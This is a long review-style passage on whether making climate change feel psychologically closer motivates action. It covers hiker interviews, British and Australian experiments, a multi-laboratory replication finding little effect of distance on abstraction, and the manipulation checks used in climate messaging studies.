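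People whose own plans were disrupted by wildfire offer another way to examine the supporters' reply. In *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, Miller and Rice (2025) analysed interviews with 66 hikers on the Pacific Crest Trail, which runs about 2,650 miles from Mexico to Canada. Miller, who hiked more than 1,200 miles of the trail, conducted the interviews during the 2022 wildfire season. Of the hikers, 58 had walked through burned forest, 47 had skipped or avoided a section because of an active fire, and 13 had fled an immediate threat.

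Most of the hikers, 55 in all, described fire making climate change feel closer in at least one way. Time, social closeness and likelihood each came up in about half of the interviews, and place in slightly fewer. Fewer hikers reported any effect on what they did. Thirty-one said the fires had influenced their general environmental behaviour, such as recycling, travel or voting, and 25 mentioned precautions against wildfire, such as clearing debris away from a camp stove. These counts include intentions as well as actions already taken. One hiker expected the motivation to last "a few months" before comfortable habits returned.

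The interviews are better evidence of how people react than of how often they do. The study had no comparison group of hikers who had avoided the fires, and the interviewer asked directly how wildfires had changed people's sense of how near climate change is, which encourages them to report a change. Only one hiker said they didn't believe in climate change, and some felt they were already doing all they could for the environment. Others blamed the fires on decades of poor forest management.

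Several hikers had no doubt that the danger was close but did not act because it was so large that they felt helpless. One called the fires "the cause of a lot of apathy", and another thought that personal choices meant little while Amazon kept delivering packages overnight. Human activity had not started the most disruptive fires that season, so being careful with a camp stove may have seemed pointless. Miller and Rice suggest that when a danger is close, people begin to think about how they would act, which makes them more aware of the obstacles.

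## The view that distance changes how people decide and not how much they act

Bringing climate change closer could make people less willing to act if a nearby danger makes them notice obstacles, as it may have done for some of the hikers. Brügger, Morton, Dessai and their co-authors raised this possibility years before the hiking study. They agree that distance affects how people think about climate change. On their reading of construal-level theory, closeness changes which considerations people weigh, which may lead them to act more, less or as much as before.

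Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) wrote *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* partly in response to disappointing results. They knew of only four experiments that had tested whether closer messages motivate people. In one, describing regional instead of national climate trends made no difference to support for policies. In another, British participants saw flood maps and photographs of either Britain or continental Europe, and the two groups' attitudes to cutting emissions did not differ. A third compared local information, global information and no information, and found no overall difference. Only the fourth was encouraging. Posters about local impacts raised engagement compared with no poster, but the researchers hadn't compared the local posters directly with the global one.

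### Three reasons why closeness may not lead to action

Brügger and colleagues (2015) start with construal-level theory. If practical matters count for more when something is near, as in the protest example, then making climate change feel closer may discourage people from cutting emissions by drawing attention to the immediate drawbacks. It may also distract people who care deeply about nature from the values that would have led them to act.

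A carbon tax of £50 a tonne would add about £14 to the monthly fuel bill of a driver who uses 120 litres of petrol. A driver who believes that polluters should pay might count that principle as 4 points in favour of the tax and the higher bill as 3 points against. If the tax is only a proposal for some future government, she thinks mainly about the principle. She gives it 80 percent of the weight and is 2.6 points in favour overall. If the tax starts next month, she thinks mainly about the bill. She gives that 70 percent of the weight and is 0.9 points against.

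Her neighbour dislikes new taxes on principle (3 points against), but he hardly drives and would gain from a rebate paid out of the revenue (4 points in favour). With the same weights, he opposes the distant tax by 1.6 points and supports the one that starts next month by 1.9. Both neighbours change sides, but their average support is 0.5 points either way. These numbers are invented, but they show how distance could change many people's minds without changing average support, which is all that most experiments compare.

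The example also shows a gap in the argument. It makes the tax feel closer, whereas a flood map makes the flood feel closer but not the tax. Brügger and colleagues' argument assumes that thinking about a nearby flood makes people pay more attention to the cost of responding to it. It may, but it could equally remind them what the tax is for.

The second reason, which does not depend on construal-level theory, is that people differ in their attachment to places. A picture of the local high street under water may alarm someone who has lived in the town all their life. A neighbour who travels constantly and feels like a citizen of the world may worry more about the planet as a whole, and someone who feels attached to nowhere may not respond to local or global messages. People also value different things about the same place, such as its wildlife, its history or the people who live there. A local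 message should therefore work only if it describes a threat to something its audience cares about.

Yet the people who care most about a place also have the most to fear from a warning about it. Homeowners who learn that their street may be lost to the sea, and see no way to respond, may cope by avoiding the news or doubting the forecast. Attachment could therefore make a local warning more or less effective for the same person, depending on whether they see an affordable response that is likely to help.

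Together, these arguments are compatible with almost any result. Caring about the place could explain a rise in support, feeling threatened or thinking about the cost could explain a fall, and these effects cancelling out could explain no change. To test the view, researchers have to predict in advance which considerations will count for more when climate change is near.

### Two experiments in Britain

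In 2016, Brügger and colleagues predicted that fear would matter more when people thought about nearby climate change, and scepticism about climate change would matter more when they thought about it at a distance. They classed fear as concrete because it is an immediate reaction, and scepticism as abstract because it is a set of general beliefs.

In the first experiment, 80 psychology students at a British university read one of two versions of a short text about climate change. The versions differed in only three phrases, which referred either to the UK or to the whole world. Average support for policies to cut emissions was almost identical, at 3.58 out of 5 in the UK group and 3.54 in the world group. Average willingness to cut one's own emissions was 3.43 in both groups.

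The groups differed more in how their attitudes were related. Among students who had read about the world, more sceptical students saw much less risk from climate change (a coefficient of -0.58, which can be read roughly like a correlation). Among those who had read about the UK, scepticism and perceived risk were almost unrelated (0.10). Fear was linked to higher perceived risk in the UK group (0.34) but not in the world group (-0.11). Scepticism was also linked to lower support for adaptation policies, such as better flood defences, mainly in the world group.

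These results match the prediction, but others do not. The researchers tested whether fear and scepticism each influenced five outcomes differently in the two groups, and found a difference in four of the ten comparisons. None of the four involved what students intended to do themselves, which scepticism influenced about equally in both groups. In the world group, more fearful students were unexpectedly less supportive of policies to cut emissions.

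The largest difference also has a simpler explanation. The UK group rated risks to Britain, such as local water shortages, while the world group rated risks to the world. Sceptics doubt that climate change is dangerous anywhere, so they should rate the risk of worldwide shortages as low. But a student who accepts climate science may also think shortages are unlikely in rainy Britain. Scepticism would then predict the worldwide ratings better, even if distance had no effect on how students thought. Brügger and colleagues acknowledge that the different questions may have distorted this result.

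Their manipulation check also did not show that the texts had made anyone think more abstractly. They asked the students to sort 30 impacts of climate change, such as famine and migration, into categories, assuming that abstract thinkers would use fewer and broader ones. The UK group used 4.3 categories on average and the world group used 4.4.

The second experiment involved 330 UK residents with an average age of 32. They read about either London and the Thames Estuary or Tokyo and the Maldives, and this time the text mentioned places more than 20 times. They also watched one of two three-minute videos. The frightening version had thunder, dead cattle and a warning of up to 6.5°C of warming by 2100, while the calm one had neutral music, live sheep on dry ground and a figure of 2.4°C. The researchers could test whether fear has more influence when climate change is near because they controlled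 how much fear the videos caused.

The frightening video made people more afraid, but it had no greater effect on perceived risk, intentions or policy support in the group that had read about the UK than in the group that had read about the world. The predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed people's own reports of fear instead of the effect of the video. Self-reported fear was more strongly associated with intentions to cut emissions in the UK group (0.37) than in the world group (0.15), and the results for perceived risk were similar. The association with policy support still did not differ between the groups.

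People who report a lot of fear may be anxious by nature, more attached than others to where they live, or afraid because they already think the risk is high. Brügger and colleagues consider all three possibilities, and any of them could explain why frightening people experimentally did not have the same result. They also didn't measure scepticism in this experiment, so the part of their finding about scepticism rests on the 80 students.

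The longer text was only slightly better at changing how distant climate change felt. In a pilot with 89 students, it did not change how close climate change felt, but readers of the UK version spotted more missing details in a set of 11 pictures (7.7 compared with 6.8), which the researchers took as a sign of concrete thinking. In the main experiment, the UK version made climate change feel closer (d ≈ 0.2), though the difference could be due to chance. It also raised people's estimates of the risk to themselves and their area (d ≈ 0.25), but not their intentions or policy support.

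If scepticism and perceived risk are unrelated in one group, a study with 40 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when the correlation in the other group is close to 0.6, which is very strong for psychology. With 165 in each, a correlation of 0.3 is enough. The student experiment is therefore useful mainly as a source of ideas, and the later test with the fear videos, which could have confirmed them, did not.

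Sample size also limits what Brügger and colleagues can say about averages. They conclude that simply bringing climate change closer is not an effective way to get people to act. Their larger experiment is good evidence against a large effect of this particular text, but it cannot show that closeness has no effect, because policy support could have risen or fallen by about 0.2 standard deviations.

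Some other experiments are consistent with the theory. In one that Keller and colleagues review, participants read about the risks of climate change either to their own country or to a distant one. Health risks raised policy support more than economic risks did when the country was their own, but less when it was distant. In several American studies, conservatives were less supportive than others after reading about distant impacts, but most people were supportive after reading about near ones, whatever their politics. This fits the idea that ideology, being abstract, influences people less when the impacts are near. Unlike the argument about costs, this idea gives campaigners a reason to emphasise local impacts to some audiences.

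But researchers have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as abstract. Brügger and colleagues class guilt as abstract and fear as concrete, and their measure of fear includes "anxious". Chu and Yang, in another study that Keller and colleagues review, treat guilt as concrete and anxiety as abstract. Unless researchers agree on such classifications beforehand, they can make the theory fit a wide range of results.

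### Measuring abstraction in Australia

In their 2019 studies, Wang and colleagues examined the theory's central link by measuring both how distant climate change felt to people and how abstractly they thought. In both surveys, people chose between two descriptions of everyday actions. "Growing a garden", for instance, could be "planting seeds", which is concrete, or "getting fresh vegetables", which is abstract because it gives the purpose. They also answered questions such as how much water the longest and shortest showers use, given an average of 62 litres, because abstract thinkers should give a wider range.

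In the first survey, neither measure was related to felt distance. The two measures were also unrelated to each other, so at least one probably doesn't measure abstraction. For the second survey, the researchers added environmental actions. Carpooling, for example, could be described as "sharing transportation with others" or, more abstractly, as "reducing the number of cars on the road". People who preferred the abstract descriptions tended to feel closer to climate change (r = -0.32 with distance), the reverse of what the theory predicts. However, many of the abstract descriptions named an environmental goal, which would appeal to anyone who already cared about the environment.

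In the experiment, which took place in 2015, students in Perth watched a video map of rainfall declining in their region over 70 years. Everyone saw the same rainfall pattern, but the researchers changed the dates so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Some students then wrote about how rainfall was changing, to encourage concrete thinking, others wrote about why it was changing, to encourage abstract thinking, and a control group did neither.

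Each student then received ten $1 coins and could put any number of them into a locked box for a charity that restores the local landscape. The researchers had already put other coins in the box so that donations would feel anonymous. Students gave $6.03 on average. Those who saw the drought as already present gave slightly less than those who saw it arriving in 2085, and were slightly less willing to make sacrifices for the environment, but both differences could be due to chance. At the end, the researchers offered a choice of chocolates and secretly noted who took the Fairtrade one. This choice also had no clear relationship with the video or the questions.

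This result is only weak evidence against campaigns that try to make climate change feel closer. Changing the date by 71 years did not measurably change how distant climate change felt to the students, so the experiment can't show what they would do if it did feel closer. Students in Perth may also have found the 2014 drought less alarming because they were already living with it. With about 90 students for each date, the researchers would often have missed a difference in donations of less than about $1.70.

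The Australian results are awkward for Brügger and colleagues too. Like the British experiments, they showed no sign that closeness by itself makes people do more. But Brügger and colleagues' explanation was that distance makes people think abstractly, and in the Australian studies distance and abstract thinking were not associated.

### Whether the theory applies to climate change

Brügger later questioned whether climate researchers should use construal-level theory at all. According to Keller and colleagues, he argued in 2020 that they often misapply it. The theory was developed for fairly simple decisions and for a passing sense of distance that changes as soon as the event moves closer or further away, but climate researchers apply it to settled beliefs about a global problem.

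A wedding has one date and one place, so a researcher can move it from next week to next year by changing a few words. Climate change spans many times and places, including last summer's heatwave, a drought on another continent and the height of the sea in 2100. Wang and colleagues note that most experiments on time outside climate research covered less than a year. People who have followed climate change for years already have a view of it, and swapping "the UK" for "the planet" three times is unlikely to change that view. This would explain why so many of the manipulation checks failed.

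Keller and colleagues describe another mismatch. Under the theory, the different kinds of distance should increase together. But when children wrote questions about climate change for a panel of experts, they tended to place present effects farther away than future ones. It makes little sense to call such a child's view of climate change close or distant overall.

If Brügger is right that the theory was never meant for this use, failed climate experiments are poor evidence against it. But then the theory can't support his own earlier argument about values and costs either, which would leave only the reasoning about attachment and threat. Even in the simpler cases the theory was designed for, a multi-laboratory test by Calderon and colleagues found "limited evidence" for its predictions.

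A more modest version of the argument about costs could hold without it. The driver in the carbon tax example can notice the £14 without thinking less abstractly, because she has to find the money next month, whereas she can ignore a bill that may never come. On this account, near decisions come with practical constraints, and the effect depends on what people must do soon, regardless of how near the harm feels.

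Researchers can also study psychological distance without relying on the theory. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, meta-analysed correlational and experimental evidence separately. Their question makes sense whether or not distance has anything to do with abstraction. Correlational surveys usually treat distance as a fairly stable belief with several dimensions, much like a political attitude, while experiments treat it as something a message can change within minutes.

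The stable version still has a problem, because distance scores partly measure doubt about climate change. In Wang and colleagues' first survey, felt distance and scepticism about climate change correlated at 0.79, and distance predicted people's choice of climate policy only when the researchers left scepticism out of the analysis.

Keller and colleagues prefer to see distance as shifting with context. In the interview studies they reviewed, people switched between discussing local and global effects, and between present and future, within a single conversation. They therefore recommend asking how distant a specific thing seems, such as a flood, the benefits of a policy or the result of one's own actions.

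They describe one such study, in which Sparkman and colleagues showed people policies that differed in where they would apply and when their benefits would arrive. People gave less support to policies that applied farther away or brought benefits later, and the two effects added up. In this study, distance changed how much people supported action, not only how they decided. However, a policy that brings benefits sooner and closer to home is also worth more to the person judging it, so the result may owe more to self-interest and discounting than to any feeling of distance.

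## Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

Both sides of the debate over making climate change feel closer assume that people think more abstractly about more distant things. Spence and colleagues relied on this assumption to infer that closeness would encourage action, as did Brügger and colleagues to argue that closeness might just as easily discourage it. The assumption looked safe until 2026, when the largest test so far found that distance has very little effect on abstraction, and possibly none.

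### The measure and the early evidence

Psychologists usually measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and gives two descriptions of each, a concrete one of how a person does it and a more abstract one of why. For "locking a door", the descriptions are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People choose the description they prefer, and their score is the number of times they pick the more abstract one. The list also includes "growing a garden", which Wang and colleagues asked Australians about.

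In the founding experiment of 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose far more abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). In 2006, Fujita and colleagues tested physical distance by asking 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved to a flat just outside either New York or Los Angeles, and to describe 13 activities in their new home. The Los Angeles group gave more abstract answers (d = 0.55). Both estimates were very imprecise because the samples were so small. Calderon and colleagues put the plausible range at 0.18 to 1.66 for time and 0.06 to 1.03 for place.

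*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments with other measures that had similar results. In one, New York University students described a video of the university's campus in more abstract language if they thought it came from Florence than if they thought it came from Manhattan. In another, people practised identifying objects from fragmented pictures. They were better at seeing the whole object if they thought they had a 5 percent chance of having to take the full test later than if they thought the chance was 95 percent.

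Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies of this direct effect and found an average of 0.475, on a scale almost identical to d. At that size, someone thinking about a distant event would think more abstractly than someone thinking about a near one about 63 times in 100. All four kinds of distance had similar effects. Independent laboratories found slightly larger effects (0.482) than current and former members of Trope's and Liberman's own laboratories (0.469), so the result did not seem to depend on the inventors' enthusiasm for their theory.

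Too few of the small studies had found low effects, which suggests that the average was too high. Luck pushes results up as often as down, so small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. A standard correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, added 39 and reduced the average to 0.299. Soderberg and colleagues thought this might be too harsh, since differences between the studies could also explain the uneven scatter. They also argued that unreliable measures would have made the effect look smaller than it is, which should partly offset the bias from missing studies. They may be right, but nobody knew the size of either bias.

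This is a serious problem because the experiments were small. The median earlier study that Calderon and colleagues examined had 70 participants. With 70 people split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups must reach about d = 0.48 to be statistically significant. So if journals published only significant results in the expected direction, the average published effect from studies of that size would be above 0.48, even if the true effect were close to zero. The average in the meta-analysis was 0.475. The match is partly a coincidence, because the studies varied in size and not all of them had significant results, but it shows that a medium-sized average is weak evidence when most of the experiments are small.

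In a 2024 preprint, which Calderon and colleagues summarise, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies using a newer correction. It combines many statistical models, some assuming publication bias and some assuming no effect, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than such small studies should have produced.

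*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, argues that this kind of correction can pull a real effect towards zero, partly because its average includes models that assume no effect. The objection is to the method in general, not to this reanalysis, but it is a good reason not to treat "near zero" as a precise measurement.

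However, the same blog, Replication Index, also published *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), in which the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analysed 3,970 test results from 200 articles on the theory. From the strength of the published results, Schimmack estimated that only about 14 percent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant. The estimate for Trope's own articles was also 14 percent, yet 74 percent of the results in them were significant. Many of the tests in the 200 articles are unrelated to the theory's main claim, so this is evidence about research habits more than about distance. Schimmack also predicted that a large replication project, then in preparation, would find effects below d = 0.2.

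### The test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues ran that project. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people. Their average age was under 22, and 69 percent were women. Each person took part in one of four experiments, with almost 3,000 people in each, and saw either a near or a distant version.

The researchers repeated the 1998 experiment on time and the 2006 experiment on place as closely as they could. The time experiment again used "tomorrow" and "next year". For the place experiment, each laboratory substituted cities in its own country, so participants in Gothenburg imagined moving either less than 5 kilometres away or to Kiruna, more than 1,200 kilometres north.

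The researchers found no suitable earlier experiment on social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same method. In the social experiment, people described the actions of an invented person. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and shared none. In the likelihood experiment, people imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95 or a 5 percent chance of happening.

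In the results below, a positive d means that people gave more abstract answers in the distant version, as the theory predicts. The last column shows the manipulation check, which measured how much farther away the distant version felt.

| Distance | Original effect (d) | Effect in 2026 (d) | Plausible range | Average abstract choices, near and distant | Difference in felt distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
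| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.98 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | -0.03 to 0.11 | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 1.22 |
| Social | no original | -0.27 | -0.34 to -0.19 | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | no original | 0.03 | -0.05 to 0.11 | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | 1.98 |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. Moving the activities from tomorrow to next year produced about one extra abstract answer for every three people. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, but five others showed a clear effect in the opposite one. Even the top of the plausible range for the effect, 0.16, is only about half the average effect Soderberg and colleagues found after correcting for missing studies.

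These experiments were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.2. The typical earlier experiment had about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, roughly the same as the chance of getting a significant result when there is no effect.

A separate project reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the SIPS conference in Budapest, drew 20 published studies at random and repeated each with two and a half times as many people as the original, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, or about d = 0.2. A failure in this kind of test means that the original result was poor evidence for the effect, which may be zero or just too small for the original study to have had much chance of finding it.

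### Why the social result came out backwards

If the theory is right, people should describe Paul's actions more abstractly than Hannah's. Instead, they described Hannah's more abstractly, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Calderon and colleagues traced the reversal to the wording of the questionnaire.

They asked about 600 people, in two separate groups, how positive the descriptions sounded. The abstract options generally sounded better. "Securing the house", for instance, arguably makes someone seem more responsible than "putting a key in the lock". This advantage ranged from nothing to about one and a half standard deviations, depending on the activity.

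Suppose people like to speak well of someone who resembles them. They will tend to choose the more flattering description of Hannah, which is usually the abstract one, so she gets a high score for abstraction. They have less reason to flatter Paul, so he gets a lower score. Closeness then appears to make people think more abstractly, even though they are only being kinder to someone like themselves.

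If this explanation is right, the gap between Hannah and Paul should be widest for activities whose abstract option sounds much better, and should disappear where both options sound equally good. The answers followed this pattern. For an activity with equally positive options, the estimated effect of social distance was d = 0.006, with a plausible range of -0.05 to 0.07. The correction therefore removes the backwards result but does not produce an effect in the predicted direction. Few of the activities have options that sound equally good, though, so this estimate relies more on the statistical model than the uncorrected one does.

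In the other three experiments, people imagined doing the activities themselves, so they had less reason to flatter one version more than the other. The same correction left the results for place and likelihood at 0.03 and raised the result for time to 0.12. The time result is slightly better for the theory but still only about an eighth of the original effect.

A reviewer had warned of the problem before the laboratories collected any data. The researchers looked at an earlier experiment on social distance, found that correcting for positive wording made no difference, and decided that the problem posed little threat. They kept the check in their plan anyway. Without it, the results might have been taken as evidence that people think abstractly about their friends.

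### The objections to the replication

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that the project fell short of the field's usual standards. It lists several faults that could have hidden a real effect and reports two new pieces of evidence that distance in time does affect how abstractly people think. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but the checks in their original report are relevant to most of these complaints.

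One complaint is that many participants weren't paying attention. About 17 percent could not correctly answer a question about the scenario they had just read, and the figure was 21 percent in the time experiment. When Calderon and colleagues left these people out, the effect of time was still 0.08, although the plausible range now just included zero. Some inattentive people will have guessed correctly and stayed in the analysis. But this much inattention can't explain the gap between the old result and the new one, because roughly nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions to shrink an effect of 0.92 to 0.08.

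The commentary also objects that some participants were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and that some translations lost the original meaning. The laboratories used 15 languages, and independent translators checked each translation by turning it back into English. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, it should have shown up in the countries that used the original English. But the results did not differ detectably by country or language, and they varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. These comparisons don't separate native from non-native speakers within a laboratory, so they answer the complaint about translation better than the one about fluency.

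Another complaint is that the scenarios were weak, confusing or confounded distance with pleasantness. The last point is fair. Someone with whom you have nothing in common is probably less likeable as well as more distant, and the researchers' own analysis shows that this distorted the social experiment. The likelihood scenario may have a similar flaw, because a friend with a 5 percent chance of getting a job will probably be disappointed. The claim that "tomorrow" and "next year" are too weak a contrast is less convincing, since the 1998 experiment used the same words and found a very large effect.

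The commentary has a stronger objection to the manipulation checks, which is that they did not test the treatments people had actually received. Calderon and colleagues had each participant rate a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that the ratings would not depend on their memory of their own scenario or on the answers they had already given. But participants first read an explanation of what it means for an event to feel close or distant, and were then asked how close "tomorrow" or "next year" feels. Almost anyone would rate tomorrow as closer. The checks show that people understand the difference when someone points it out, but not that they had it in mind while choosing between descriptions of painting a room.

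The effects were also no larger in laboratories where the scenarios felt more different. This is weak evidence, because each laboratory had only about 38 people in each experiment, so its results were mostly noise.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* reanalyses some of the project's data and adds a new replication, and both show an effect of time on abstraction. The original report also found this effect, and found it to be slightly larger after correcting for positive wording, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Calderon and colleagues themselves mention a 2023 study in which a modified version of the questionnaire seemed to give larger and more reliable effects. So time may well have a real effect on abstraction. But the commentary offers no new results for place, social distance or likelihood, and the theory needs all four kinds of distance to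 work in the same way.

A defender could also say that the questionnaire captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. It contrasts why people do things with how they do them, but the theory also covers, for example, whether people think in broad or narrow categories. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about measurement and favors revising the theory as evidence comes in over declaring it a success or a failure.

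This defence could also undermine earlier evidence for the theory. Before the project began, the researchers tested five measures of abstraction on computers by asking people to think about events in abstract or concrete terms. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as expected, and the effect was very large (d = 1.42). Psychologists designed the other four measures for use on paper, and they may work better that way. But if they don't work, many of the studies that seemed to support the theory relied on measures that could not detect abstraction.

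### What climate campaigners can still argue

The result weakens Spence and colleagues' case for making climate change feel closer, which relied on closeness making people think more specifically. If moving an event from next year to tomorrow barely changes how specifically people think about it, a map of local flooding probably doesn't change that much either.

This does at least as much damage to Brügger and colleagues' argument. Without a link between distance and abstraction, the theory gives no reason to expect fear to matter more when climate change is near, or scepticism to matter more when it is distant. It also can't explain why American conservatives, in some studies, responded better to nearby impacts than to distant ones. That finding may still be correct. Perhaps local impacts are easier to believe, or seem less like a demand to make sacrifices for foreigners.

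The arguments from discounting, immediate costs and attachment to a place do not depend on the theory, and neither do the polls showing how many people already expect climate change to affect them.

Campaigners who want people to think concretely can describe events in concrete terms, which is simpler than making them seem closer. Asking people directly to think in concrete or abstract terms changed their answers by 1.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for changing the date. Some of that difference may be obedience, since people who have just been told to think abstractly know which answers to give. But a message can be concrete whatever the date, for example by describing a flood in 2080 street by street. Concreteness may not lead people to act, however. In the Perth experiment, writing in concrete terms made no clear difference to donations.

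The replication may not fully apply to climate change. Its participants thought about washing clothes and paying the rent, at most a year ahead, while climate messages often concern decades. Soderberg and colleagues found that the effect of time depended on how far apart the two dates were, so a larger gap might produce a clearer result. But Wang and colleagues' surveys give little reason to expect this, since people who felt farther from climate change did not think more abstractly in either survey.

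Another possibility is that distance changes people's decisions as the theory describes, but for some other reason. Calderon and colleagues did not test such decisions. In a second meta-analysis, Soderberg and colleagues had found medium-sized effects on them too. In one experiment, people cared more about whether a promotional offer was attractive, and less about whether it was convenient, when the offer was unlikely to go ahead. Abstraction can hardly be the cause if distance affects it so little. Even if a rise of one standard deviation in abstraction changed a decision by half a standard deviation, distance's effect of 0.08 on abstraction would change the decision by only 0.04 standard deviations. Either the effects on decisions are exaggerated as well, or something else produces them. For example, people may not bother to think through the practical details of something that will probably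 never happen.

A campaigner doesn't need to know which, as long as closer messages get people to act. Langlais and colleagues' meta-analysis of climate studies directly tests whether they do.

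## Whether messages reduce felt distance and whether that leads to action

A campaign to make climate change feel closer can fail because its messages are too weak to reduce felt distance, or because climate change does feel closer to people but they still do nothing more about it. Stronger messages could solve only the first problem.

### Three ways to change distance

In most experiments, one group sees a near impact of climate change and another sees a distant one. Some of the 51 experiments that Keller and colleagues reviewed compared impacts in the United States with impacts in Indonesia, and others compared present impacts with future ones. Researchers usually described the impacts in text, often written like a news report, though some used videos or maps and one used a video game. The method is realistic because anyone who describes an impact has to say where and when it happens.

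However, changing where or when a harm happens usually changes the harm itself. A flood in Miami and a flood in Jakarta differ in how many households have insurance and how many people are likely to die. Warming also builds up over time, so the impacts forecast for 2100 are generally worse than those forecast for 2030. If both dates worry readers equally, distance may not matter to them, or they may give less weight to the later harm but find it severe enough to make up the difference.

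Researchers also define "near" differently. According to Keller and colleagues, a "near" impact was sometimes in the participant's own community and sometimes anywhere in their country. A "far" impact could be in a foreign country or across the whole world, which includes the participant's home. The distant future began ten years away in one study and at the end of the century in another. The same text could therefore count as near in one study and distant in another.

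*How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (2025), a working paper, adds that most experiments do not test the four kinds of distance independently. For example, a story about Indonesian farmers in 2080 is remote from American readers in time and place, and its characters are strangers. If the readers are unmoved, researchers cannot tell which kind of distance was responsible. The working paper instead describes disasters to people and varies each kind of distance separately.

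Other researchers keep the harm the same and change only how far away it seems. Two Canadian teams, one of them Soliman and colleagues, did this with timelines, some of which ended much later than others. When a line covers more years, the gap between now and a given year takes up less of it, so that year looks closer. For example, on a line that starts in 2010, the year 2020 is two-thirds of the way along if the line ends in 2025, but only 13 percent of the way along if it ends in 2085. A similar method has people scroll across a computer map from their own country to a remote one. When the map is zoomed out, they scroll a shorter distance and the remote country seems closer.

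A third approach is to change the date or place of a policy instead of the harm. In one experiment, 1,520 Americans chose between plans to phase out fossil-fuel cars by dates between 2020 and 2050. Such experiments can show governments which timetable people prefer, but they reveal little about felt distance. None of the policy experiments in the review measured how distant the policies seemed, and an earlier start brings forward the costs as well as the benefits. In another policy experiment, people who already felt close to climate change supported both immediate and future policies, whereas those who felt far from it supported only future ones, perhaps because they didn't want to pay for a policy yet.

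### How much felt distance changes

Keller and colleagues found 23 experiments in which researchers checked whether the treatment had changed felt distance or, in a few cases, how abstractly people thought. Thirteen succeeded on every kind of distance they targeted, and another seven succeeded on some. This is a better record than one might expect from the failures in Britain and Perth.

Whether an experiment changes felt distance seems to depend on its method. In the review's list of individual studies, which classifies a few results slightly differently, all seven experiments that kept the harm the same changed felt distance as intended. Of the 16 that compared near and distant impacts, eight fully succeeded. Keller and colleagues suggest that changing how far away a particular year or place seems may be easier than changing how distant climate change seems in general, which is what campaigners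 mostly want to do.

A "successful" check also means only that the difference was statistically significant, and a large experiment can detect a tiny difference. The table below gives the size of the difference in some of these studies. Where the review reports the share of variance explained, the conversion to d assumes two groups of equal size.

| What differed between the groups | Participants | Difference in felt distance (d) |
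|---|---|---|
| Text about near or distant impacts | 508 Britons | 0.87 for place, 0.47 for social distance |
| Video about near or distant impacts | 333 Australians | 0.46 for social distance, 0.35 for place, 0.29 for likelihood, 0.20 for time |
| Images of near or distant impacts | 450 Americans | 0.30 for place, no clear difference for the rest |
| Text about near or distant impacts or solutions | 1,282 Americans | 0.13 for place, 0.11 for social distance |
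| Long or short timeline | 147 Canadian students | 0.36 for time |
| Map zoomed out or in | 240 and 251 Americans | 0.45 and 0.33 for place |
| Living with or without regular flooding | 325 French residents | 0.59 for distance from flooding |

The text that 1,282 Americans read counts as a success, although it changed felt distance by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Brügger and colleagues' text about London and the Thames had a larger effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, but counts as a partial success because their sample was too small to rule out chance. The size of the effects is therefore more useful to a campaigner than the number of successes.

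The Australian video, which Jones and colleagues tested, changed felt distance in time so little that the difference could be due to chance. This may be why distance in time did not explain the video's effect on concern and intentions. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a message did make climate change feel sooner.

The French comparison is a useful benchmark, although it is not an experiment, since nobody assigned people to live in places that flood. The people who lived with regular flooding felt closer to it by about 0.6 standard deviations. Leaflets and three-minute videos probably don't usually have a larger effect than that.

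Participants also answer the check minutes after reading the message. Someone who has just read that floods will reach their town may report that climate change is close because they now know about the floods, because the floods feel more real, or because they can see which answer the researchers expect. Keller and colleagues recommend separating the first two. A flood forecast can change people's factual beliefs about where and when impacts will happen, while the timelines and maps are meant to influence how remote a given place or date feels.

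People's existing beliefs also limit a message's effect. Brügger and Pidgeon interviewed 32 Swiss residents who had just read about either local or global impacts of climate change. They found that people switched between the local and global perspectives and adjusted what they had read to fit what they already believed.

### The Maldives experiments

*Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018), by Schuldt, Rickard and Yang, describes the best-known attempt to change felt distance without changing the harm. Americans scrolled across a map to the Maldives, a low-lying island nation that faces severe damage from climate change. Those whose map was zoomed out judged the islands to be closer than the other participants did. In the second of two experiments, participants also watched a video about the threat to the islands and summarised it. Those with the zoomed-out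 map used more concrete language, as construal-level theory predicts, but were no more supportive of climate policy.

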